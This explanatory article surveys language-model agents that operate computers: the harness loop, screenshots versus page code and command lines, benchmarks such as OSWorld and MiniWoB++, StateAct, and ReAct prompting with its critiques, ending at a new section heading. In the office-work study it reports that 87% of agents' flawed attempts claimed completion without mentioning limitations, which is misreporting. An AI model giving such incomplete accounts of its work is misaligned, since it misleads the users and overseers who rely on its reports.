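# Language model agents that operate computers: prompting, feedback, recursion and the limits of their reasoning

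## What a computer-using agent is and how it runs

A computer-using agent is a language model that operates a computer to complete a task someone has described in ordinary words. It works through the interface that people use, receiving pictures of the screen and answering with mouse clicks and keystrokes. Some agents also read the code behind a web page or type commands into a terminal. Typical tasks are filling in a form, changing a setting, or moving figures from one program to another.

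A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and most current models accept images as well as text. The input to a single call to the model is the prompt. A model by itself has no mouse or keyboard and keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an ordinary program called the harness builds each prompt, carries out the action the model specifies, and returns the result. The context is all the text and images available to the model when it produces its next output. It normally includes the task, the current screen, the earlier actions and some record of earlier screens. Every model has a maximum context length.

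An observation is what the agent receives at one step, and an action is what it does in response. A trajectory is the full record of observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt.

### The loop

The harness repeats a short cycle. The lines below condense the minimal agent that Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues published in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a platform for measuring the speed of computer-using agents:

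```
history = []
repeat at most 500 times:
    observation = take_screenshot()
    actions = choose_actions(task, observation, history)
    if actions is None: stop
    execute(actions)
    add (observation, actions) to history
```

`choose_actions` calls the model. The rest is conventional code and would run the same way if a person picked the actions.

An attempt can end when the agent chooses to stop or when it reaches a step limit. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktop software, gave the agent the special actions DONE, for a finished task, and FAIL, for a task it judges impossible. It also cut off every attempt after 15 steps, whereas the 2026 listing allows 500. A separate verifier, which is a checking program or sometimes another model, scores the attempt by examining the trajectory and the final state of the machine, so choosing DONE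 does not in itself earn a score.

In mathematical terms the agent is a policy, written π(a_t | c_t): a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action a_t when the context is c_t. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, define the context as

c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

that is, every observation and action so far, ending with the newest observation. The task instruction belongs to the observations. Because the policy gives probabilities, two runs of the same task can take different paths.

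The policy takes the whole history as input because the latest screen shows only part of the computer. Xie and colleagues model a task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The machine has a true state s_t, which covers every file, every open program and every message on the mail server. An action moves it to a new state s_{t+1}, and a reward function scores the outcome between 0 and 1. The agent receives an observation o_t instead of s_t. If o_t is a screenshot, it leaves out whatever is below the edge of a window, in another tab or on the disk.

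A harness can also capture the screen too early. Common harnesses wait about two seconds after each action before taking a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built one that responds within milliseconds, but with it the mean task time of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. In one run, the agent opened a Save As dialog, but the screenshot didn't show it because the application had not drawn it yet. The agent requested a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later, which showed the dialog.

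### One task, step by step

Suppose an agent is told to find the latest invoice in the inbox, enter its amount in cell C12 of the expenses spreadsheet, and save the file. The mail program is open in front of the spreadsheet. A successful trajectory could look like this, with the actions in OSWorld's notation, where numbers are pixel positions on the screen.

| Step | What the screenshot shows | Action |
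|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inbox sorted by sender; among the first twelve messages is an invoice of 2 June | click(640, 52), write('invoice'), press('enter') |
| 2 | Search results: one invoice of 2 June, one of 30 June | click(410, 188) |
| 3 | The message of 30 June, amount due 1,240.00 | click(220, 1058), the spreadsheet's button on the taskbar |
| 4 | The spreadsheet, with C12 empty | click(505, 432), write('1240'), press('enter') |
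| 5 | The spreadsheet, with 1240 in C12 | hotkey('ctrl', 's') |
| 6 | A dialog about which file format to keep | click(1010, 590) |
| 7 | The spreadsheet, no dialog | DONE |

At step 1 the right invoice is in the inbox but not on the screen. An agent that assumed the first screenshot showed the whole inbox would open the invoice of 2 June and carry out every later step correctly but with the wrong amount. At step 4 the amount is no longer visible, and the model can type it only because step 3 is still in its context. The dialog at step 6 would stop a fixed script that expected the file to save at once, but the model receives it as another observation in the loop and can respond to it.

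Grounding means turning an intention, such as "open the latest invoice", into an action that is possible on the current screen, such as click(410, 188). A model can have the correct plan and still click on the wrong row.

The harness determines how much of the history the model can still see. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a harness for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, that keeps the current screenshot and the two before it and reduces older turns to text. The screenshot of the invoice would then be gone by step 6. If the model had misread the amount at step 3, it would have to go back to the message to compare the cell with the original.

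The table also shows that one step can hold several actions. On a set of 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting averaged about 7 steps and 20 actions per task. When Aggarwal and colleagues allowed it only one action per screenshot, its score stayed at 91.6% but the mean time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

Harnesses can have bugs that are easy to mistake for model errors. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote a test application that records the input it receives, and compared that record with the input requested. One common way of sending keystrokes typed ">" instead of "<" and dropped accented letters. A harness for Google's Gemini models scrolled up when the model issued a command to scroll down, and one for Qwen3.5 released the Ctrl key before the click that required it to be held.

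Even without such bugs, a model's score depends on both the harness and the reasoning effort setting. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 61.8% through the direct interface and 75.6% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. At medium effort, it did better through the direct interface, scoring 75.6% compared with 67.6% inside Codex.

### Computer control before language models

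This loop predates language model agents. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform on which agents complete web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks and demonstrated them on real websites, and the researchers saved the web traffic so that every run used the same pages. The project also produced MiniWoB, a collection of small artificial web pages with one task each.

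*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended the collection into MiniWoB++, which became the standard test for the next several years. Each page measures 160 by 210 pixels and comes with a goal in text. Most tasks give a single reward at the end, +1 for success and −1 for failure. The library now holds over 100 environments, according to Farama, the organisation that hosts its documentation. The tasks in Farama's *Environments List* include clicking a particular button, choosing an item from a drop-down list, operating a date picker, and finding the line that bisects an angle. The pages take little computing power to run and the scoring is exact, but they resemble a real desktop only loosely.

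The agents of that period were neural networks trained for these tasks by behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. In behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict what a human demonstrator did on a given screen. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, and training makes those that led to reward more likely. Random clicking almost never completes a form, so a network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning rarely receives a reward to learn from. Cloning from a few demonstrations produces different errors. Liu and colleagues observed cloned agents pressing "Submit" before they had ticked all the boxes, probably because every demonstration ends with that click while the boxes differ. Other agents repeatedly ticked and unticked the same box.

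They used demonstrations to narrow the agent's search instead of having it copy them. For example, their program turned one recording of a person forwarding an email into a loose recipe: click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box, click "Send". The agent then explored only actions that fitted such a recipe, and its successful attempts became training data for a second, more flexible network. With 10 demonstrations per task, the success rate on a small email inbox rose from 43% to 99%. But the method scored 0% on a task of up to 12 steps that required acting on every matching post in a social media feed.

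Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, instead collected far more data. They paid 77 people to record over 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 MiniWoB++ tasks, about 6,300 hours of work, and trained one network, CC-Net, on all of them with a combination of cloning and reinforcement learning. Its mean score matched that of the human participants. With only a thousandth of the data, about six hours, the demonstrations gave no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone.

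CC-Net was still narrow. For text entry, the environment provided a list of the strings each task required. Its performance fell by 75% without the page's underlying code. It also scored zero on a task that required finding and deleting a file in a Unix terminal, although it could handle other tasks that involved pressing keys. Humphreys and colleagues could not explain the failure. Training on all the tasks together helped with each one, so some skill carried over between them, but every test task was also in the training set, with its own demonstrations and reward.

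### What prompting a general model changed

That requirement made the approach impractical for new work, since nobody will record thousands of demonstrations and program a reward to have one invoice copied into a spreadsheet. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) took an existing general language model and described the task to it in the prompt. They needed no task-specific reward and only a handful of demonstrations per task, where earlier systems had used tens of thousands. The demonstrations go into the prompt as worked examples and do not change the network. Their example tasks include the terminal task on which CC-Net had scored zero.

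*CAAP* (2024), a paper on an agent that works from screen images alone, compares the two approaches. CC-Net needed 2.4 million demonstrations, while Kim and colleagues' prompted agent averaged above 92% success with fewer than 100. The averages cover different sets of tasks. CC-Net attempted nearly the whole suite, but the prompted agent depended on the page's HTML, which limited the tasks it could take on. The prompted agent still needed far less data because its model had already learned from general text what an inbox is and what forwarding means, whereas CC-Net had to learn all of this from recordings of clicks.

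Developers still train models specifically to operate computers. Aggarwal and colleagues list a series of these models, often trained in practice environments generated in large numbers. The training now aims at computer use in general, and users still give their own task in a prompt.

Kim and colleagues note that earlier attempts to have language models click and type through prompting alone did worse than trained networks. Researchers have since made three main additions to the bare loop. The first is reasoning in the prompt. In Yao and colleagues' ReAct method, the model writes out its thoughts between actions, which changes the context but not the computer. The second is feedback, which means giving the model information about how an attempt went or, as in Kim and colleagues' Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), having it criticise and rewrite its own output. The third is recursion,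 in which a model hands a subtask to a fresh copy of a model and receives only the result, so that the details never fill its own context.

As of December 2026, agents do short, well-specified tasks at or above human level. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best agents score 98% on 52 office tasks using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Long workflows are harder. On OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-6 Astra needs about 53 steps per task instead of 7, the best mean score that Aggarwal and colleagues measured was 76.9%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

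## Choosing between screenshots, page text and code

The agent in the invoice example worked from screenshots. It could also have read the same inbox and spreadsheet as text, taken from a page's code or from the files on disk. The choice affects which mistakes the model can make and how much each step costs.

### What each kind of observation contains

Page code is the HTML of a web page, or the DOM, which is the browser's live version of the page after its scripts have run. It includes the names of buttons and fields, as well as text below the edge of the window. It exists only for web pages, can take up a lot of context, and leaves out anything the page draws as an image. For example, Artificial Analysis notes that Microsoft's online Office programs draw much of their interface on a canvas, an area that a script fills with pixels, so a program can't read the cells in Excel for the web from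 the page source.

The accessibility tree is a list of the controls in a window, with each control's type, label and position. Operating systems provide it for screen readers, so it covers desktop and phone applications as well as web pages. Its quality depends on the application's developers, who may leave an icon unlabelled. It also describes only the interface. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the tree nor a screenshot shows things like battery history, background processes or notification logs.

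A screenshot works for any program with a window, and it shows layout, colours and photographs. But the model has to read every value from pixels, and each new image adds to the cost of the next call. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 looks the same whether it contains a typed number or a formula.

An agent with a terminal receives the text its commands print and an exit code, a number that indicates whether a command ran without an error. An exit code of zero means there was no error, but it doesn't show that the command changed the right file. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes terminal feedback as cleaner than a screenshot but warns that commands have larger effects and are harder to reverse. A stray click often just opens the wrong menu, whereas a mistaken delete command can remove a whole folder.

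### Actions and how grounding fails

Each type of action needs something different from the model, so grounding goes wrong in different ways.

| Action | What the model must supply | Typical grounding failure |
|---|---|---|
| Click on a named element | A label, or the element's address in the page code | No element has that name, or several do |
| Click on coordinates | A pixel position | The click lands next to the right control |
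| Keystrokes | Text or a key combination | The text goes into whichever field is active |
| Shell command | A command and exact file paths | The command runs correctly on the wrong file |
| Program interface | A function that the application, or an add-on to it, provides | No function exists for the operation |

A model that acts by giving coordinates can choose the right button and still miss it by a few pixels. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) illustrates this error with an early smartphone agent. The harness can also change what the model types. In input tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, one common setup passed typed text through a command shell, which replaced a variable's name with a file path. RCI tries to prevent grounding errors by checking each action in three steps, which a later section describes.

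### Office work from screenshots alone

Misplaced clicks are now rare in the best agents. The 98% scores in the Artificial Analysis study of December 2026 came from 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. Each task had a short brief and some input files. A conventional program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. The models had 15 browser tools, one tool for running several browser actions in a single call, and one for ending the task. They received no document text or accessibility tree and had no direct access to the files. Most tasks allowed 120 turns.

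The models that reached 98% were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, each at its maximum reasoning setting. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that required following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9% and Terra 99.6%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the benchmark harder, for example by revising tasks until a model failed, but found no fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

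The researchers also audited where seven of the models lost points. Reading errors, such as misread values, made up between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. Five models, including Terra and Opus, lost nothing to errors in clicking, typing or saving, so the weak point had moved from acting on the screen to reading it.

The agents rarely reported these errors. Their instructions were to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations. Running the task again often didn't help. For the four models the study checked for this, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong every time.

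The study then repeated the tasks without a browser, giving the models the same briefs and files, and tools to run code, view an image and finish. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher at a half to a third of the cost. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, and one by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. The comparison slightly disadvantages code because some briefs still named actions in the Office interface, such as cutting with Ctrl+X. On a separate set of 25 longer banking tasks, each with a median of 10 source files, code cut Terra's cost by about 80%. Price is therefore the main reason to prefer code for a model that can already use the browser reliably.

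### Solving graphical tasks from the command line

Code works for office work because most office tasks end in a changed file or setting, and a program can often make that change without opening a window. One OSWorld task asks the agent to fill the blank cells in B1:E30 with the value above each one. The agent can do this with a few lines of Python using openpyxl, a library that reads and edits Excel files, instead of working down the columns in the spreadsheet program as a person would. The grader accepts the result because it checks only the final state.

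Epoch AI, a research group, went through 361 OSWorld tasks by hand. About 15% needed only a terminal, and in another 30% scripts could replace much of the clicking. The reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl although its harness included no code tools.

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested coding agents on the same benchmark without adding any method for controlling the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, or 71.8% after an audit of the results, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.5 working through the screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) made a similar comparison on 343 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% through the screen, in an average of 622 seconds. With commands and scripts it passed 67.2%, but was more than four times as fast, averaging 141 seconds.

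Phones allow the same approach. Gu and colleagues ran coding agents on Android through ADB, a developer tool that sends commands to the device. Deleting a video took seven steps on the screen but three with commands: list the folder, delete the file, and list the folder again. Working with a language model, they wrote command-line solutions for 103 of the 116 tasks in one phone benchmark and 101 of the 117 in another.

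The researchers also wrote 45 types of task that are awkward to do on a touchscreen, such as deleting every file of one type or finding which apps have access to the user's location. The command-line agents succeeded on 61% to 69% of these and the screen agents on 22% to 33%. The interface probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the tasks were chosen to favour commands, and several of the command-line agents used frontier models while the screen agents used open models of at most 32 billion parameters.

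### When the command line breaks

Some state is available only through the application. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the audio editor Audacity that requires adding a track with four chapter labels to a project. Agents that worked through the screen used the program's menus and succeeded. Agents that worked from the command line had prepared commands, called skills, which didn't reliably create the label track. These agents often saved the project with the original audio intact but the labels missing.

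Applications can also keep content where no outside program can read it. In the phone tests by Gu and colleagues, some tasks had no command-line solution because they depended on shopping-cart totals or on detail labels in Google Maps, which the apps displayed in their own panels and no public interface provided. Others had no such solution because they required taking a photo, recording sound, drawing freehand, or copying figures from a photographed receipt.

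Required formats cause less obvious failures. When a person creates an object through an application's menus, the application assigns default names and internal identifiers. An agent that creates the object with commands has to reproduce those conventions itself. Zhou and colleagues found agents producing objects with the correct structure but the wrong identifiers, so the objects failed the check.

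Researchers measured how much gaps in command-line skills matter by running the same 440 tasks across 18 applications through the screen and through the command line, with the same goals, starting states and checks. Agents on the command line could change results only through the skills or the application's own commands, and could not edit files directly. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen and 24.3% through the skills. The newer GPT-5.5 passed 48.2% through the skills, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. After the researchers supplied the missing operations, GPT-5.5 passed 69.3%. They used knowledge of the checks to do this, so 69.3% is an estimate of what complete skills would allow, not a score to expect on new software.

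Even with the repaired skills, GPT-5.5 passed only 41.7% of the spreadsheet tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 61.1% using the screen. In the Artificial Analysis study, by contrast, code did slightly better on office work. Although both setups are called "command line", the results probably differ because the models in that study could edit the files with any code they liked, while GPT-5.5 had a fixed menu of commands.

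Agents that work through the screen also do badly on some tasks. One task required a four-page diagram with named shapes and connectors, which all the command-line agents completed and every screen agent failed. The screen agents had to place each shape manually and ran out of steps before finishing.

### StateAct: reading program state before pixels

Since both interfaces have gaps, a harness can use code for most of the work and the screen for the rest. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness of this kind and a formal argument for it. If s is the computer's true state, a screenshot is f(s), a rendering of that state, and a direct query, such as reading a cell with openpyxl, is g(s). Two different states, s₁ ≠ s₂, can produce the same picture, f(s₁) = f(s₂). No model, however good its vision, can then tell from the picture which state the computer is in. If the task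 requires a formula in the cell, the agent's success depends on s and cannot be determined from f(s).

An agent working through the screen can select the cell to see its formula, but that takes extra steps, and the agent has to think of doing it. The argument also doesn't apply to work where appearance is the goal, such as image editing or page layout.

StateAct's main agent has a shell, Python and a file editor, but no mouse. It first finds where an application stores its data, using the model's knowledge of common programs and searching the disk when that isn't enough. If it can't do part of the job through files or page code, or if that part needs an action such as dragging across a canvas, it passes the part to a separate agent that works from screenshots. Another agent handles web pages through their code. Before the task ends, a further model call inspects the saved result, with access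 to the task and the machine but not to the main agent's account of its work. In one case, this check found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar, although a copy in the Downloads folder was complete.

Yang and colleagues tested the harness with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 long workflows of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Binary completion, the share of tasks in which every requirement was met, rose from 20.6% with screenshots to 26.9% with the harness, about seven more tasks. The partial score, which gives credit for the requirements met, rose from 54.8% to 61.6%, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. On the shorter OSWorld tasks, the two methods scored almost the same, 78.4% and 77.3%.

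The main agent called the screenshot specialist in only 28 of the 108 tasks, but the partial score dropped to 43.2% when the researchers replaced that specialist with a smaller model. A version with only a shell scored 45.9%, below the screenshot agent, although it also lacked the final check and the other helpers.

Even when the agent read the state exactly, it sometimes drew wrong conclusions from it. In 38 of the 79 tasks that fell short, the main cause was a wrong value or a misread instruction. The final check passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results it examined, largely because it interpreted the source material as the main agent had and reached the same wrong value.

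Newer models have also weakened the cost argument. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, working only from screenshots, earned 75.0% partial credit at $7.39 per task on a subset of the same benchmark. The tasks differ somewhat, but a better model seems to have matched StateAct's cost per task without its harness. Some developers now train one model to use both interfaces. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), commands made up 40.7% of that agent's actions on OSWorld and 55.1% on the longer benchmark.

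### Delay, batching and speed

An observation is slightly old by the time the agent acts on it. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting took 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task, of which the computer's processing accounted for 12.7. Over about six steps, the remaining time comes to roughly 13 seconds per step for the model and any waiting it requests. If a new email arrives in that time and pushes the inbox down a row, a click on the old coordinates opens the wrong message, while a click on a named element would still find the right one. *OSWorld 2.0* deliberately includes tasks in which the environment changes while the agent works.

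Batching, or sending several actions in one model call, saves time, but the agent doesn't see what happens between the actions. If it clicks a cell, types an amount and presses Enter in one batch, a missed click can put the amount in the wrong cell. Batching therefore suits sequences with a predictable result, such as filling in a form that is already open.

Speed benchmarks measure time differently. The platform that Aggarwal and colleagues built times an agent from when it receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit. It leaves out setup and scoring, and its averages include failed attempts. Artificial Analysis instead divides the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model generates) by the model's output speed. This gives 1.9 minutes per office task for Terra and 7.8 for Opus, but these are not the times a user would wait.

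Under the first method, the amount of text an agent generates strongly affects how long it takes. Kimi K3 at its maximum setting and GPT-6 Astra at high both scored 89.6% on OSWorld, but Kimi generated more than six times as many tokens and took 444 seconds per task, compared with Astra's 101. Reducing reasoning can also make an agent slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds at its low setting and 268 at medium, because at low it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text as key combinations.

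Another way to save time is to use a small model for routine steps. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained two small monitoring programs to detect when the agent is stuck or its progress needs checking. Only then does the system switch to a larger model. This cut costs by up to 74.6% and delay by up to 45.8%, with success rates comparable to using the large model throughout.

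### A short guide to choosing

- For a result that is a standard file, such as a spreadsheet or document, start with code. Open the finished file in its application if the layout matters.
- For an ordinary web page, use the page code and click on named elements. Switch to screenshots if the page draws its content on a canvas.
- For image editing, or for an application that offers no other way in, use screenshots. Check important figures against the source, since misreading is the most common error.
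- For long workflows across several programs, provide both a shell and the screen, and keep backups of any files the shell can change.
- Batch actions only when their effects are predictable, and take a new screenshot before sending, deleting or paying for anything.

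## Prompting the agent to reason between actions

In the invoice example, the agent searched the inbox before opening a message because the latest invoice could have been below the edge of the window. A model that outputs only clicks and keystrokes cannot work that out in words. In ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, the model writes a short text before some or all of its actions, and the harness keeps that text in the context. Yao and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on question answering, a text game and a shopping website, and many later agents copied it.

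### How ReAct works

An ordinary agent picks each action from a fixed set A, such as clicks, keystrokes and commands. ReAct enlarges the set to

Â = A ∪ L,

where L contains every possible piece of text. At each step the model either acts on the computer or writes something, which Yao and colleagues call a thought. An action from A changes the computer and produces a new observation. A thought â_t produces no observation and changes only the context:

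c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t).

The thought affects the next action because it becomes part of the model's context. An action-only agent draws its action from π(a | c), while a ReAct agent first draws a thought τ from π(τ | c) and then an action from π(a | c, τ). If the thought is "this list is in order of sender, not date", the agent is more likely to search and less likely to click the first visible invoice. A mistaken thought can also make the wrong action more likely.

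L, the set of possible sentences, is unlimited, so an untrained network could hardly discover useful ones by trial and error. ReAct therefore depends on a model already trained on general text. The 2022 experiments mainly prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights.

The model learns the format from worked examples in the prompt. A person writes each example by solving a similar task and typing out their thoughts alongside their actions. The prompts in the 2022 paper contained one to six examples, followed by the new task. In the text game, a thought is a line that begins with "think:", and the program replies "OK." instead of passing the line to the game.

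The model can use thoughts to split a goal into steps, pick out the relevant part of an observation, or recall everyday knowledge, such as where people keep a desk lamp. It can also use them to record its progress or to change the plan when something unexpected happens.

The examples also determine how often the model writes a thought. Yao and colleagues used dense thoughts, one before every action, for question answering, where the model has to interpret each search result. Sparse thoughts, which the model writes when it decides to, suit games and websites, where a task can take more than 50 actions and most of them need no explanation.

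### The invoice task with and without thoughts

The two invented traces below start from the first screenshot of the invoice task, where the invoice of 30 June is out of sight.

| Step | Action only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | click(410, 236), the invoice of 2 June | *Thought: I need the latest invoice. This list is in order of sender, so a later one may be further down.* click(640, 52), write('invoice'), press('enter') |
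| 2 | click(220, 1058), the spreadsheet's button | *Thought: There are invoices of 2 June and 30 June. I need the one of 30 June.* click(410, 188) |
| 3 | click(505, 432), write('980'), press('enter') | *Thought: The amount due is 1,240.00. It goes in C12.* click(220, 1058) |
| 4 | hotkey('ctrl', 's') | click(505, 432), write('1240'), press('enter') |
| 5 | click(1010, 590), to keep the file format | hotkey('ctrl', 's') |
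| 6 | DONE | *Thought: This dialog is about the file format. The task doesn't ask for a change.* click(1010, 590) |
| 7 | | DONE |

The action-only agent enters the amount from the wrong invoice and finishes without an error message. It could have searched first, since a model can choose the right action without writing down a reason, but writing a thought first makes that choice more likely.

The thoughts in the right-hand column are sparse, and the model writes none at steps 4 and 5. The thought at step 3 also puts the amount into the context as text, so the model can still read it if the harness later drops the screenshot but keeps the model's text. If the model misreads the amount, though, the thought will contain the error, and later steps will probably repeat it.

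A person can also read the thoughts to see why the agent chose an action. Yao and colleagues showed that editing a thought during a run could correct what the agent did next.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Two of the four tests were about facts. In HotpotQA, the model answers questions that require information from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, it labels claims as supported, refuted, or impossible to decide. The agent had three actions: search for a page and read its first five sentences, find the next sentence containing a given string, and finish with an answer.

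Yao and colleagues compared ReAct prompts with versions that left out the thoughts, the actions or both. Keeping the thoughts but not the actions is called chain-of-thought prompting, and the model answers from memory. The scores are the percentage of PaLM-540B's answers that were correct.

| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
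| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Most common of 21 reasoning-only answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, with the vote as a fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points on each test, but on HotpotQA, ReAct still scored two points lower than reasoning alone. Combining the two methods worked best, either by taking a majority vote among sampled answers when ReAct ran out of steps, or by switching to ReAct when fewer than half of the sampled answers agreed. Models trained specifically for these tests scored far higher, at 67.5 and 89.5.

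The researchers then labelled 200 HotpotQA attempts by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each of two methods, ReAct and reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of the failures with ReAct. Faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. In the remaining 29%, the answer was right but did not match the wording of the reference answer.

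The 47% includes a failure common with ReAct, in which the model gets stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next piece of text. If a search adds nothing new, the context hardly changes, and the most probable continuation may well be the same search again.

Thoughts made a larger difference on the two tests with longer sequences of actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it somewhere. The best of six ReAct prompts completed 71% of 134 games. The best action-only prompt completed 45%, and BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations per task type, completed 37%. The paper's reported 34-point gain over trained agents compares the best ReAct run with BUTLER's best run, but the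 six ReAct prompts averaged 57%. The comparison also excludes a stronger trained agent because its training had covered all the task types together.

WebShop is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy an item that fits a description. With one worked example in the prompt, ReAct bought a fully suitable product in 40.0% of 500 tasks, about 10 points more than action-only prompting (30.1%). The two trained agents succeeded in 29.1% and 28.7% of tasks, and human experts in 59.6%.

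The researchers also used ALFWorld to test whether the content of the thoughts matters. They restricted the thoughts to describing the current state and what the agent still had to do, in the style of an earlier robotics method called Inner Monologue. The best score dropped from 71% to 53%. Without thoughts that broke the goal into parts, the agent often misjudged when it had finished one part and what to do next.

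### Do the thoughts help, or the examples?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) challenged this account in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They ran the ALFWorld prompts on newer models and changed one aspect of the worked examples at a time. They concluded that the thoughts have little effect and that success depends mostly on how closely the examples resemble the new task. The table gives some of their success rates, in per cent.

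| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All reasoning moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| One of two examples from a different task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
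| Both examples from a different task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

Moving the reasoning to the start raised the scores of all three GPT models by 17 to 20 points. This is good evidence that the models don't need to alternate thoughts and actions in this game. But the prompt still includes the reasoning, so the change affects only when the model reasons. The result also depends on a predictable setting, because the household does not change unless the agent acts, and every task of one type follows the same outline. In the invoice task, by contrast, the model can't compare 2 June with 30 June until it has seen the search results.

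The placebo test, which is more direct, replaced the useful thoughts with a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. If the thoughts did nothing, scores should have stayed level. GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed about level, winning roughly three more of its 134 games, and GPT-4 improved. But Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest score with standard ReAct, dropped from 34 wins in 60 games to 18. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance. Verma and colleagues mention it but still treat the results as refuting ReAct's claim. Their table supports a narrower conclusion, that the content of the thoughts mattered a great deal for one model and little or not at all for some others.

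The synonym results also depend on the model. The researchers replaced names in the examples, such as "spraybottle" with "aerosolbottle", and left the new game unchanged. GPT-3.5-Turbo then failed almost every game, while Claude lost about four of 60 and GPT-3.5-Instruct did slightly better than before.

Every model did worse when its examples came from a different task. When neither example matched the new task, no model scored above 7%, although the tasks share most of their actions. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it was shown how to put one object somewhere and then asked to put two objects there. The problem seems to lie in relying on worked examples, and probably not in the thoughts between actions, because success also fell when all the reasoning came at the start, from 46.6% to 10.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A longer prompt with one example of every task type worked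 about as well as the standard one for the three models that could fit it in their context.

The same three researchers published a peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), which adds the action-only prompts missing from the first paper. Claude 3 Opus scored 56.6% with thoughts and 43.3% without. Thoughts also raised GPT-3.5-Instruct's score by about 7 points, but lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's by about as much. The strongest single result against ReAct in either paper came from a later version of GPT-4, which scored 26.7% with thoughts and 70.0% without.

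One possible reason is that a model can write a sensible thought and still fail to turn it into a valid command. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct gave an invalid command 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so about 80% of the time. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it wrote explanations before its commands, and the program reading them accepted only bare commands. Bhambri and colleagues used the same program for all models, so the zero reflects GPT-4o's output format and is little evidence about its planning.

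Their WebShop results add little because no model scored above 8% with any prompt, which is too low to tell the prompts apart reliably. GPT-4 scored 8% without thoughts and 4% with them, a difference of two purchases in 50 tasks.

Yao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their Inner Monologue test is relevant evidence in their favor, since PaLM scored 18 points lower when its thoughts were less useful. They also described ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt, but all six of their ALFWorld prompts used examples of the right task type, so they never tested the mismatch between example and task that lowered every model's performance in the later experiments.

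### Reasoning moves from prompts into training

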